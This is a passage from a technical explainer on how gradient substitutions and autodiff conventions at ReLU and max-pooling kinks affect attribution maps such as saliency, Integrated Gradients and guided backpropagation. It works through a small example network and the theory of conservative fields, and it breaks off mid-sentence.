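# How gradient substitutions at ReLU, max-pooling and other nonsmooth operations change attribution maps

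## What do attribution methods compute, and where do ReLU and max-pooling complicate it?

A feature attribution method scores each feature of an input by how much it mattered to one of a trained model's outputs. The set of scores is called an attribution map. For image classifiers, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists these maps among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers.

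Many attribution methods get their scores from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. Many of these methods also alter backpropagation at operations where the network's function has a kink (a point where it is continuous but its slope changes abruptly), multiplying by something other than the true derivative. The resulting maps often look better, but researchers disagree about whether they still describe the network, because the derivative was what connected the map to it.

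### The classifier and its backward pass

An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per class, called a logit. A final softmax step converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, when generating images that maximise a class score.

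A few kinds of layers sit between the pixels and the logits. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and usually adds a constant, called the bias, to each sum. A convolution is a linear layer that reuses the same small set of weights across the image. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window, called the winner. ReLU has a kink at zero, and max-pooling has one wherever two entries tie for the maximum.

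*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU as the norm in modern architectures, though two of the image models it tests, ResNet101 and MobileNetV4, still use ReLU in whole or in part.

The backward pass runs from the chosen output to the input and multiplies by a local factor at each operation. At a linear layer the factor is the weight. At a ReLU it is the gate: 1 if the number that entered the unit was positive, 0 if it was negative (exactly at zero, the software has to pick a value). At max-pooling the winner receives the whole signal and the other entries receive nothing. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the pass for a network of linear layers and ReLUs as a single product:

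gradient = (W₁ᵀ M₁)(W₂ᵀ M₂) … (Wₙᵀ Mₙ) v

Here W is a layer's weight matrix, M is the diagonal matrix of that layer's gates, and v selects the output to explain.

A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and each passes through a ReLU first, which changes nothing as long as the inputs are positive. Two hidden units follow:

a = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2)
b = ReLU(x1 + x2)

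The first output is a + b and the second is b − a. We can treat them as the logits of two classes. At the input (3, 1), a is 1 and b is 4, so the outputs are 5 and 3.

All the gates are open at this input. For the first output, the backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at both a and b. Input x1 has weight 1 into both units, so its gradient is 1 + 1 = 2. Input x2 has weight −2 into a and 1 into b, so its gradient is −2 + 1 = −1. The full gradient is (2, −1). For the second output, the signal is −1 at a and 1 at b, so the gradient is (−1 + 1, 2 + 1) = (0, 3).

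### Linear regions

Once its gate is fixed, a ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, which is a linear operation. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) uses this to show that the inputs sharing one pattern of gates form a convex polyhedron, on which the network is linear up to a constant. Max-pooling divides its input space similarly, according to which entry in each window is largest. *Mad Max* (2018) gives the possible number of pieces as the window size raised to the power of the number of windows, so a layer with 100 windows of four entries could have up to 4¹⁰⁰ pieces. A linear region of the whole network is a set of inputs on which every gate and the position of the largest entry in every window stay the same.

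Inside a region, the gradient predicts changes in the output exactly. The region around (3, 1) contains the positive inputs for which x1 is greater than 2·x2. If x2 rises from 1 to 1.4, the first output falls by 0.4, to 4.6, as the gradient predicts. If x2 rises to 2, the gradient predicts 4, but the output is 5 because the gate of a closes at x2 = 1.5.

The function is continuous at that border, but its gradient jumps. The inputs (3, 1.49) and (3, 1.51) both give a first output of 4.51, but the gradient is (2, −1) at the first and (1, 1) at the second. The sign for x2 therefore flips between two inputs that would look identical as images. Other weights produce such jumps too. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, regions that differ in one gate have different slopes. There can also be many borders,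 because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, according to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020).

### Saliency maps and Gradient×Input

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the gradient of the class score. Their saliency map is the absolute value of this gradient, using the largest value across the colour channels at each pixel. For the example network, the two saliency maps are (2, 1) and (0, 3).

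*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) introduced Gradient×Input, which keeps the gradient's sign and multiplies each entry by the corresponding input entry. The paper justified it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. At (3, 1), it gives (6, −1) for the first output and (0, 3) for the second.

Those scores add up to 5 and 3, the two outputs. Attributions are called complete if they sum to the output, or to its difference from the output at a reference input (the baseline). The scores are complete here because the example network has no bias terms. Doubling both inputs doubles every weighted sum and flips no gate, so the output doubles too. The function is therefore a straight line starting at zero along the ray from zero through the input, and its value at the input equals gradient times input, summed over the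 features. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) states this for ReLU networks without biases. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that it still holds with max-pooling, since scaling a window does not change which entry is largest.

With biases, the scores may no longer sum to the output. Adding a bias of 1 inside unit b raises the first output at (3, 1) to 6, but the gradient and the input don't change, so the scores still sum to 5. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the output exactly equals the gradient with respect to the inputs times the inputs, plus the gradient with respect to the biases times the biases. They add that the running averages in batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, also act as biases and are often much larger than the explicit ones.

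Hesse and colleagues measured how much this matters on three ImageNet classifiers by comparing Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and is complete by construction. With an all-zero baseline, the two methods differed by 79 to 98 percent on the ordinary networks. They differed by at most 1.2 percent on versions trained without biases, which lost less than 1.5 points of top-5 accuracy. We should therefore not expect Gradient×Input attributions to add up as neatly on a standard classifier as they do on the example network.

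Multiplying by the input also has a side effect that *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out. If black is coded as zero, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

### Two senses of "faithful"

People want attribution maps to be faithful to the model, but they use "faithful" in at least two senses. It can mean that the map gives the local slope of the function, which is how the output responds to very small changes in the input, or that the map predicts how the output changes when someone removes inputs or alters them substantially.

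*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show how an input's slope differs from its contribution to the output. Suppose future capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to future capital if it goes into the second. But if an investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses the ranking by slope, though both rankings are correct.

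In a linear model, you can convert between the two by multiplying by the input, but this fails when the model has kinks. The table compares the scores for the example network with the effect of setting each input to zero in turn.

| At the input (3, 1) | First output, a + b | Second output, b − a |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (0, 3) |
| Gradient×Input | (6, −1) | (0, 3) |
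| Fall in output when x1 alone, or x2 alone, is set to zero | (4, −1) | (2, 3) |

In the second column, the gradient for x1 is correctly zero, because a small change in x1 does not change the second output. But setting x1 to zero lowers that output from 3 to 1. As x1 decreases from 3, the gate of a closes at x1 = 2, and below that the output depends on x1. The map therefore gives the correct local slope but is misleading about the effect of removing x1.

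Completeness only constrains what happens when all the inputs are set to the baseline together. Ancona and colleagues generalise it to Sensitivity-n, which requires that, for every set of n features, the scores sum to the change in output when those features are removed. They prove that none of the five methods they compare, including Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, satisfies this for every n unless the model behaves linearly. These methods give each feature a single score, which cannot represent interactions between features.

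In a related result, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise linear functions in general, no map can be complete and also stay constant within each linear region, as the gradient does. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, but a map has only D entries to represent them.

Some of the disagreement between methods therefore involves no error, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

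### Why people replaced the gradient

Raw gradient maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on image labels, and reached a 46.4 percent top-5 error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge (the winner, which was trained on the localisation task, had 29.9 percent). But the maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object.

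Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the kinks cause the scattered pixels in gradient maps. They moved in small steps from an image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, even relative to the gradient's largest entry. These swings are repeated jumps like the earlier one between (2, −1) and (1, 1). They left open whether the scattered pixels accurately describe how the network decides.

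Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argued that saliency maps are not noisy. They pasted a patch of random pixels into the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and trained a network on the result. The saliency maps were nonzero in the patch even though it carried no information about the class. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, which seems too strong. Ordinary training doesn't force the weights on a useless patch to exactly zero, and if they are not zero, the output does respond to the patch. The experiment establishes a property of the network, that it can be sensitive to pixels irrelevant to the task.

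Later evidence also indicates that at least part of the graininess comes from the function that the network learned. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical networks with ReLUs rounded off to different degrees. On each dataset, networks with sharper kinks had more fine-grained gradient maps on average. However, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the method.

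The other complaint was that a gradient can be zero even when the input affects the output, which is usually called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar et al., 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. At the second point, a ReLU is inactive and both gradients are zero. The paper notes that multiplying the gradients by the inputs doesn't help, because the product is still zero.

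A natural response to both complaints is to change the backward pass. The gradient is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and nonlinearity slopes along it. Ancona and colleagues replace f′(z), the slope of a nonlinearity at its input z, with another function, g(z). Gradient substitution means using a different factor at some operation in the backward pass while leaving the forward computation unchanged. It takes a few lines of code. Sixt and colleagues analyse eight methods that modify backpropagation instead of using the gradient.

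The forward computation does not constrain the new factor, so the result need not be the gradient of any function. In the example network at (3, 2), the gate of a is closed and the true gradient of the first output is (1, 1). A backward pass that treats the gate as open returns (2, −1), which has the wrong sign for x2, since the output rises when x2 rises. Multiplying by the input gives scores of (6, −2), which sum to 4, while the output is 5.

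## What does automatic differentiation return at a kink, and can that change an attribution?

Automatic differentiation is the part of a library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX that runs the backward pass. Inside a linear region, it returns the exact gradient, up to rounding. On the border between two regions, the network usually has no gradient, but the software still returns a vector. The example network has such a border where x1 equals 2·x2, because the input to unit a is zero there. At the input (2, 1), which is on this border, the first output is 3, and the gradient is (2, −1) on one side and (1, 1) on the other. So even an unaltered backward pass involves a choice of which vector to return at a border, and it helps to know how much that choice can change an attribution map before judging altered backward passes.

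### The Clarke subdifferential

The usual replacement for the gradient at a kink is a set of vectors called the Clarke subdifferential. It contains every limit of gradients at differentiable points approaching the kink, along with all weighted averages of those limits. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) states the definition for locally Lipschitz functions, whose slopes stay bounded near every point. Such functions have a gradient everywhere except on a set of zero volume, so there are always points near a kink where the gradient exists.

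ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval [0, 1]. For a maximum, each entry tied for the largest value contributes a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The subdifferential is the set of all weighted averages of these vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1), it includes both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). For the example network at (2, 1), the subdifferential is the line segment between (1, 1) and (2, −1), whose midpoint is (1.5, 0).

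At a kink, libraries pick one of the possible derivatives for each operation. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) reports that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports that when entries tie in max-pooling, these libraries send the whole gradient to the first tied entry in index order.

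With the default ReLU derivative of 0 at the kink, the example network's gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 1). If the default were 1, the gradient would be (2, −1), and x2 would appear to count against the class. The corresponding Gradient×Input attributions are (2, 1) and (4, −1). Both sum to the output, 3, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

### Why the chain rule fails

Each of these conventions is a legitimate derivative of its own operation. One might hope that multiplying them together gives a legitimate derivative of the network, but it doesn't always. Consider

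f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. If a library uses s as the value of ReLU′(0), then at x = 0 the first term contributes s and the second contributes −s × (−1) = s, so backpropagation returns 2s. With the usual choice of s = 0, it returns 0 instead of the correct slope of 1.

Setting s to ½ would give the correct derivative in this example but not in others. ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, but backpropagation returns s² + s for it, which is ¾ instead of 1 when s is ½. No single value of s is correct for both formulas.

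The minus sign in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) causes the problem. With a plus sign, the function is |x|, and backpropagation returns s − s = 0 at x = 0, where s is the value the software uses for the derivative of ReLU at zero. That result belongs to the Clarke set [−1, 1]. With the minus sign, the two terms each have the Clarke set [0, 1], and these add up to [0, 2], but the Clarke set of the whole function contains only 1. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that the Clarke chain rule generally holds only as an inclusion. The true set is contained in the set that the chain rule builds, so the software may return a vector outside the true set. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, point out that even −ReLU alone violates the regularity conditions behind most older optimisation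 theory, so the problem arises in about the simplest network possible.

Nor does the answer depend only on the function. Bertoin and colleagues note that, for any number s,

ReLU(x) + s·(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x)

is equal to ReLU(x), because the bracket is always zero. A library with the usual default nevertheless returns s for it at x = 0. Someone could write a program that computes plain ReLU and has a reported slope of 1,000 at the kink.

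The gradient of max(x1, x2) at a tie also depends on which formula is used to compute it. With ReLU′(0) = 0, x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) gives (0, 1), and x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) gives (1, 0). A third formula, ½[x1 + x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)], gives (½, ½), although all three compute max(x1, x2) exactly.

Nesterov's lexicographic derivative keeps the chain rule intact. It fixes a list of directions and differentiates along each in turn, so each ReLU's slope at zero depends on which way its own input is moving. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), increasing x from zero raises the first ReLU's input and lowers the second's. Their slopes are then 1 and 0, which gives the correct total derivative of 1. According to the survey, this works for compositions of smooth functions with max, min and absolute value. A library that uses one fixed number for ReLU′(0) does not use this method.

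### Conservative fields

Bolte and Pauwels answer this by starting from integration. An ordinary derivative has the property that adding it up along a path gives the change in the function. They take that property as the definition. Let D assign to each point a nonempty, closed and bounded set of vectors, with the technical condition that limits of its members are also members. Then D is a conservative field for f if, along every path γ(t) from t = 0 to t = 1,

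f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)) = ∫ v(t) · γ′(t) dt

for whatever vectors v(t) we select from D at the points of the path. (The path has to be absolutely continuous, which rules out only very irregular ones.)

The definition allows incorrect values at isolated points. For a constant function on the real line, Bolte and Pauwels give a field that contains only 0 almost everywhere, but is {−1, 0, 1} at x = 0 and [0, 2] at x = 1. A path that moves through one of these points spends no time there, and a path that stays there has zero velocity, so the extra values contribute nothing to the integral. For the same reason, the 0 that software returns for the derivative of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at the origin does not affect the integral.

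The looser definition allows a chain rule, so if each operation in a network has a conservative field, multiplying these fields gives a conservative field for the whole network. The Clarke sets of ReLU and max are conservative fields, so any backward pass that uses elements of these sets returns a member of a conservative field for the function it differentiates.

Bolte and Pauwels also prove that a conservative field contains only the ordinary gradient except on a set of zero volume. By the integral formula, the field's slope along any straight line matches the function's at almost every point of the line. Applying this to all lines parallel to a coordinate axis gives a match at almost every point in the space, and repeating it for every axis determines the whole vector. It follows that the Clarke subdifferential is the smallest conservative field whose sets contain all weighted averages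 of their elements.

This is useful here because nearly all the functions that networks compute have conservative fields. The theorem covers every locally Lipschitz function that is semialgebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. ReLU and max-pooling networks are in this class. The theorem also covers larger "tame" classes, which Bareilles and colleagues use to sort the common activation functions. Sigmoid, tanh and Swish belong to a class that allows the exponential function, and GELU needs a somewhat larger one. The theory requires continuity, so it doesn't cover a hard routing step, where the output itself jumps.

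Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, considers continuous functions built from finitely many smooth formulas, each applying on its own part of the input space. The "piecewise gradient" at a point is the gradient of whichever formula applies there. Traoré proves that this is always a selection from a conservative field, which collects the gradients of all the formulas whose parts touch the point. However, the piecewise gradient need not belong to the Clarke subdifferential. For example, we could define |x| as x for positive numbers, −x for negative numbers and 5x at zero. The function is unchanged, but its piecewise gradient at zero is 5, which is outside the Clarke subdifferential [−1, 1]. Traoré observes that older theorems already covered ReLU networks, so for them the new result adds a more explicit description of what the conservative field contains.

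The other result, in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026), is about networks with a layer that projects its input onto a set defined by linear constraints. The paper treats the set of all possible outputs of automatic differentiation as the network's derivative, and shows that its rule for the projection layer is conservative. Boustany uses a similar "backprop set" for ordinary networks and proves that, in exact arithmetic, it contains a single vector for almost all weights.

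Most of this literature is about training, so it deals with gradients with respect to the weights. The theorem about conservative fields applies whichever variables we differentiate by. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) likewise states that, for a ReLU network as a function of its input, automatic differentiation gives the true first and second derivatives inside each region, while the second derivatives it gives on the borders are a convention of the program.

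Some stronger guarantees for weights, however, do not carry over to inputs. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning*, prove that, for fully connected networks, the returned gradient is correct on every open set of weights where the training loss is continuously differentiable. But the small network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative with respect to the input is 1 everywhere, and the default still returns 0 at the origin. Varying the biases of the two ReLUs separately would stop their kinks from cancelling, so the function would no longer count as smooth there. An attribution method varies only the input, so the kinks still cancel.

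### Which backward rules are derivatives of something?

The theorem separates tie conventions from the gradient substitutions used elsewhere in the attribution literature. Two conventions for ReLU′(0) differ only on borders, which have zero volume. A backward rule that differs from the gradient on a set of positive volume cannot be a selection from any conservative field of the network, so it is not a generalized derivative even in this broad sense. Sharing a max-pooling signal among entries is therefore a gradient substitution unless the entries tie, in which case sharing it evenly is a convention.

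Treating the gate of a as open everywhere is also a substitution, because it returns (2, −1) instead of (1, 1) wherever x1 is less than 2·x2. But (2, −1) is still the gradient of another function, 2·x1 − x2, which the network would compute at positive inputs if unit a had no ReLU. The map therefore correctly describes a different model, one that agrees with the original wherever the gate of a is open. This is a weaker result than we wanted, but it would be useful to know when a rule has even that much connection to the original network.

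There is a test for it at the borders. Suppose that a rule returns the vector g on one side of a flat border and h on the other, and that some continuous function F has these as its gradients. Pick two points p and q on the border. Moving from p to q just inside the first side changes F by g · (q − p), and moving just inside the second side changes it by h · (q − p). Because F is continuous, both numbers must approach F(q) − F(p) as the two routes close in on the border. Hence

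(g − h) · (q − p) = 0

The two vectors must have equal components parallel to the border, but their components perpendicular to it can differ by any amount. If a rule is constant inside each of finitely many flat-sided regions that fill the input space, then meeting this condition at every border is also enough for F to exist.

The true gradient of the example network passes this test. Its border runs in the direction (2, 1), and both (2, −1) and (1, 1) have slope 3 in that direction. Gradient×Input scores sum to the slope in the direction of the input, and the input (2, 1) points along the border, so every choice of ReLU′(0) gave the same sum there. Bolte and Pauwels prove the general version, which they call a projection formula. They divide the space into smooth pieces of every dimension (regions, the walls between them, the edges where walls meet, and so on). At each point on a piece,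 all the vectors in the conservative field have the same slope in the directions that stay within the piece.

Now add one more layer to the network, a unit

c = ReLU(a + b − 4)

and explain c. Near the input (2, 2) the gate of a is closed, so c switches on where x1 + x2 passes 4, along a border with direction (1, −1). On the side where c is off, any backward pass that respects the gate of c returns (0, 0). On the other side the true gradient is (1, 1), whose slope along the border is 0, so the test holds. The rule that treats the gate of a as open returns (2, −1) there, and its slope along the border is 3. No continuous function has this derivative. Someone who followed the border from (1, 3) to (2, 2) just above it and came back just below it would add up a change of 3 on returning to the starting point.

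This failure cannot happen in a network with a single hidden layer if the new factor at each unit depends only on that unit's input. Any such factor g(z) is the slope of some activation function G(z), so the map is the gradient of the network with G in place of ReLU. In a deeper network, the substitution leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the original activations still determine where the later gates open and close, while the slopes come from G. These gate boundaries are generally inconsistent with the new slopes, so the map may not be the gradient of any function.

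### Integrated Gradients along a tie

So far the convention at a kink has mattered only for inputs that lie exactly on a border. Integrated Gradients looks safer still, because it averages over a path and a single point on a path has no weight. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

These attributions sum to the integral of the gradient along the path, which equals the change in output from baseline to input, so they satisfy completeness. If the path crosses kinks without running along them, the convention for the gradient at a kink doesn't affect the result.

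But a straight path can also run along a kink for its whole length. For max(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the two entries tie at every point on the path. If the software passes the gradient to the first tied entry, the attribution is (1, 0). If it passes the gradient to the last, the attribution is (0, 1), and if it splits the gradient evenly, the attribution is (½, ½). Each attribution sums to 1, the change in output, as the definition of a conservative field requires.

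A complete attribution can even have the wrong sign. Boustany tests a "hybrid" rule for max-pooling, which adds (1 − β) times the first-entry vector to β times the even split. The result is in the Clarke subdifferential when β is between 0 and 1. For larger β it is outside, but the rule is still conservative. With β = 10, the attribution for our example would be (−4, 5), which is still complete but has a negative first entry, even though increasing either input cannot lower the maximum.

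A tiny change to the input removes the ambiguity but doesn't make the attribution more stable. At (1, 0.99), the first entry is larger everywhere on the path except the baseline, so the attribution is (1, 0) under every convention. At (0.99, 1), it is (0, 1). Of the three answers at the tie, only the even split treats the two inputs symmetrically, but the attribution still jumps on both sides of it.

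The example network has the same problem at (2, 1), because the path from an all-zero baseline to this input lies entirely on the border x1 = 2·x2. The table lists the resulting attributions for three values of ReLU′(0), along with those for a second function, x1 − x2, written as ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

| ReLU′(0) | First output of the example network, from (0, 0) to (2, 1) | x1 − x2 written with two ReLUs, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
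|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| ½ | (3, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (4, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Sum in every case | 3 | 0 |

In the middle column the function has a kink, so any of the three answers is defensible. In the right-hand column the function is linear and its attribution should be (1, −1), but the default setting gives both inputs a score of zero. The same method can therefore produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

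### How often do inputs land on a kink?

In exact arithmetic, randomly drawn weights put a ReLU exactly on its kink with probability zero, but rounding on a computer can put it there. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the same starting weights and batches of images. One copy used ReLU′(0) = 0 and the other used 1. Their weights stayed identical until iteration 65, then diverged because an input to one of the ReLUs was exactly zero. The smallest ReLU inputs in each batch, in absolute value, were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, about the resolution of the 32-bit arithmetic that libraries use by default. In 64-bit arithmetic, the copies no longer diverged.

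They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the two settings gave different gradients. Boustany ran a similar count for max-pooling, comparing the first-entry convention with the even split and ignoring differences small enough to be rounding error.

| Share affected | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fully connected network on MNIST: sets of weights with at least one affected batch | 100% | 40% | 0% |
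| ReLU, same network: batches | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| Max-pooling, VGG11 on CIFAR-10: sets of weights with at least one affected batch | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Max-pooling, same network: batches | 100% | 46.67% | 0% |

In any given batch, ReLU inputs very rarely landed exactly on the kink. When they did, the median difference at 32-bit precision was 25 times the size of the gradient. Ties in max-pooling were far more common.

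The consequences for training seem modest. Bertoin and colleagues reported that setting ReLU′(0) to 0 rather than 1 raised ImageNet test accuracy by more than 10 points in two runs. Boustany notes that they published an erratum in 2023 reporting a considerably smaller effect on learning. Boustany's own networks trained about equally well with β anywhere from 0 to 100, and became unstable only when β reached the thousands.

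Neither study computed an attribution map. Both measured gradients with respect to the weights, and in max-pooling the choice of convention can affect these far less than it affects gradients with respect to the pixels. Boustany considers max(t·x), where t stands for a weight and x for four pixels that all equal 1.4, as in a flat patch of an MNIST image. Because the pixels are identical, the derivative with respect to t is 1.4 under both conventions, apart from a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷. The gradient with respect to the pixels, at t = 1, is (1, 0, 0, 0) under one convention and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) under the other.

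Attributions can still depend on the convention where the 64-bit column shows zero. Boustany finds that at 64 bits every set of weights falls in what he calls the compensation zone, where ties occur but all conventions lead to the same weight gradient in exact arithmetic. Some of these ties are harmless for attribution too. When a pooling window contains only zeros from closed ReLUs, a closed ReLU blocks the signal whichever entry receives it. But when ties come from flat image patches, the convention decides which of several identical pixels gets the credit. More precise arithmetic doesn't remove these ties, and neither does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, since a flat patch stays flat as it is scaled towards black.

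The damage should mostly be limited to scores moving around within an area where the pixels look alike. For most images, being close to a kink probably matters more than being on one. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16, an image classifier with ReLUs and max-pooling. The Gradient×Input map changed by 1.5 percent, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 percent for the other backward rules they tried. They link this to the jumps that Gradient×Input makes whenever a ReLU switches, which no choice of ReLU′(0) can remove.

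## What do deconvolution and guided backpropagation show?

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both change the backward pass at ReLUs by removing negative signals. Their maps look much cleaner than gradient maps, with recognisable outlines instead of scattered pixels.

### Three rules for the same ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns in an image activate a single hidden unit. They ran the image through the network, set every other activation in the unit's layer to zero, and passed the remaining one back down to the pixels. This downward pass puts the signal at the position of the maximum in each max-pooling region, using positions (called switches) recorded during the forward pass. It sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU and applies the same filters, flipped, at each convolution. They zeroed negative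 signals because a ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so they reasoned that a valid reconstruction of its output shouldn't contain any either.

Deconvolution is nearly a gradient computation, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out. Both methods convolve the signal with the flipped filters, and the switches send it to the same place as the gradient of max-pooling does. They differ mainly at the ReLU, where the gradient passes the signal back if the unit's input was positive, whereas deconvolution passes it back if the signal itself is positive.

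In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built an image classifier without max-pooling, which left deconvolution without switches. It then failed to produce recognisable images for the higher layers. They suggested that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it and the method needs information about the particular image. Their solution, guided backpropagation, passes a signal back through a ReLU only where both the ReLU's forward input and the signal itself are positive.

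z is the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and R is the signal that reaches the ReLU from above in the backward pass. The table gives the three rules and their results for the example network.

| Method | Signal passed on | First output at (3, 1) | First output at (1, 1) | Second output at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Deconvolution | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
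| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

For the first output at (3, 1), all three rules let the signal through a and b, so 2 and −1 reach the ReLUs on the two inputs. The gradient keeps both numbers, but the other two rules replace −1 with 0. A zero in these maps can therefore mean either that an input has no effect or that increasing it lowers the output.

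At (1, 1) the gate of a is closed. The gradient and guided backpropagation block the signal there and return (1, 1). Deconvolution ignores the gate and returns (2, 0) again, so x2 gets a score of zero even though increasing x2 would increase the output.

The attribution for the second output, b − a, changes more. The backward signal at a is −1, which deconvolution and guided backpropagation both remove, leaving only the signal at b. Input x1 then gets a score of 1, although a small change in x1 does not affect this output.

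Image classifiers normally don't apply a ReLU to the pixels themselves, so their maps can still contain negative values. The input ReLUs in the example represent a lower layer in a deeper network.

Springenberg and colleagues removed negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activation they wanted to visualise. That makes sense for showing what excites a unit, but less sense for explaining a classification, where evidence against a class also matters. They also stated that neither method computes a true gradient, and called the result an "imputed" gradient.

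"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" supports guided backpropagation with visual comparisons. It replaces the strides in a trained network with max-pooling to obtain switches, and finds that guided backpropagation works equally well with and without them. Because that network was trained without max-pooling, the paper repeats the comparison on a network trained with it. Guided backpropagation again gives cleaner images than deconvolution.

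Zeiler and Fergus did find their pictures useful. The image patches that most strongly activated one feature map seemed to have little in common, until the pictures showed that it responded to grass in the background. Pictures of the first two layers of an existing classifier revealed gaps in the frequencies its filters covered and artefacts from its large stride. Smaller filters and a smaller stride fixed these problems and improved accuracy. Deconvolution can therefore be informative about hidden units, especially in low layers, where the signal passes through few ReLUs.

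### RectGrad raises the threshold

Kim and colleagues, who argued that saliency maps are noisy because networks let irrelevant features through, proposed a stricter rule called Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad. It multiplies the signal R by the unit's activation a and passes R on only if

a · R > τ

where τ is a threshold. At the end, it multiplies the map by the input and sets negative scores to zero.

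With τ = 0, the condition holds exactly when the activation and the signal R are both positive, so RectGrad equals guided backpropagation times the input, with negative scores removed. Deconvolution requires adding a tiny positive number to every activation, so that none is zero and the sign of the product of activation and signal depends only on R.

In practice, τ is a percentile of the products in each layer. Suppose only the larger of the two products in each layer of the example network gets through. For the first output at (3, 1), the products are 1 at a and 4 at b, so only b passes its signal. The signals at the inputs are then (1, 1), with products 3 and 1, so only x1 passes. The final scores are (3, 0), compared with (6, 0) for τ = 0 and (6, −1) for Gradient×Input.

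To justify the rule, Kim and colleagues consider the function

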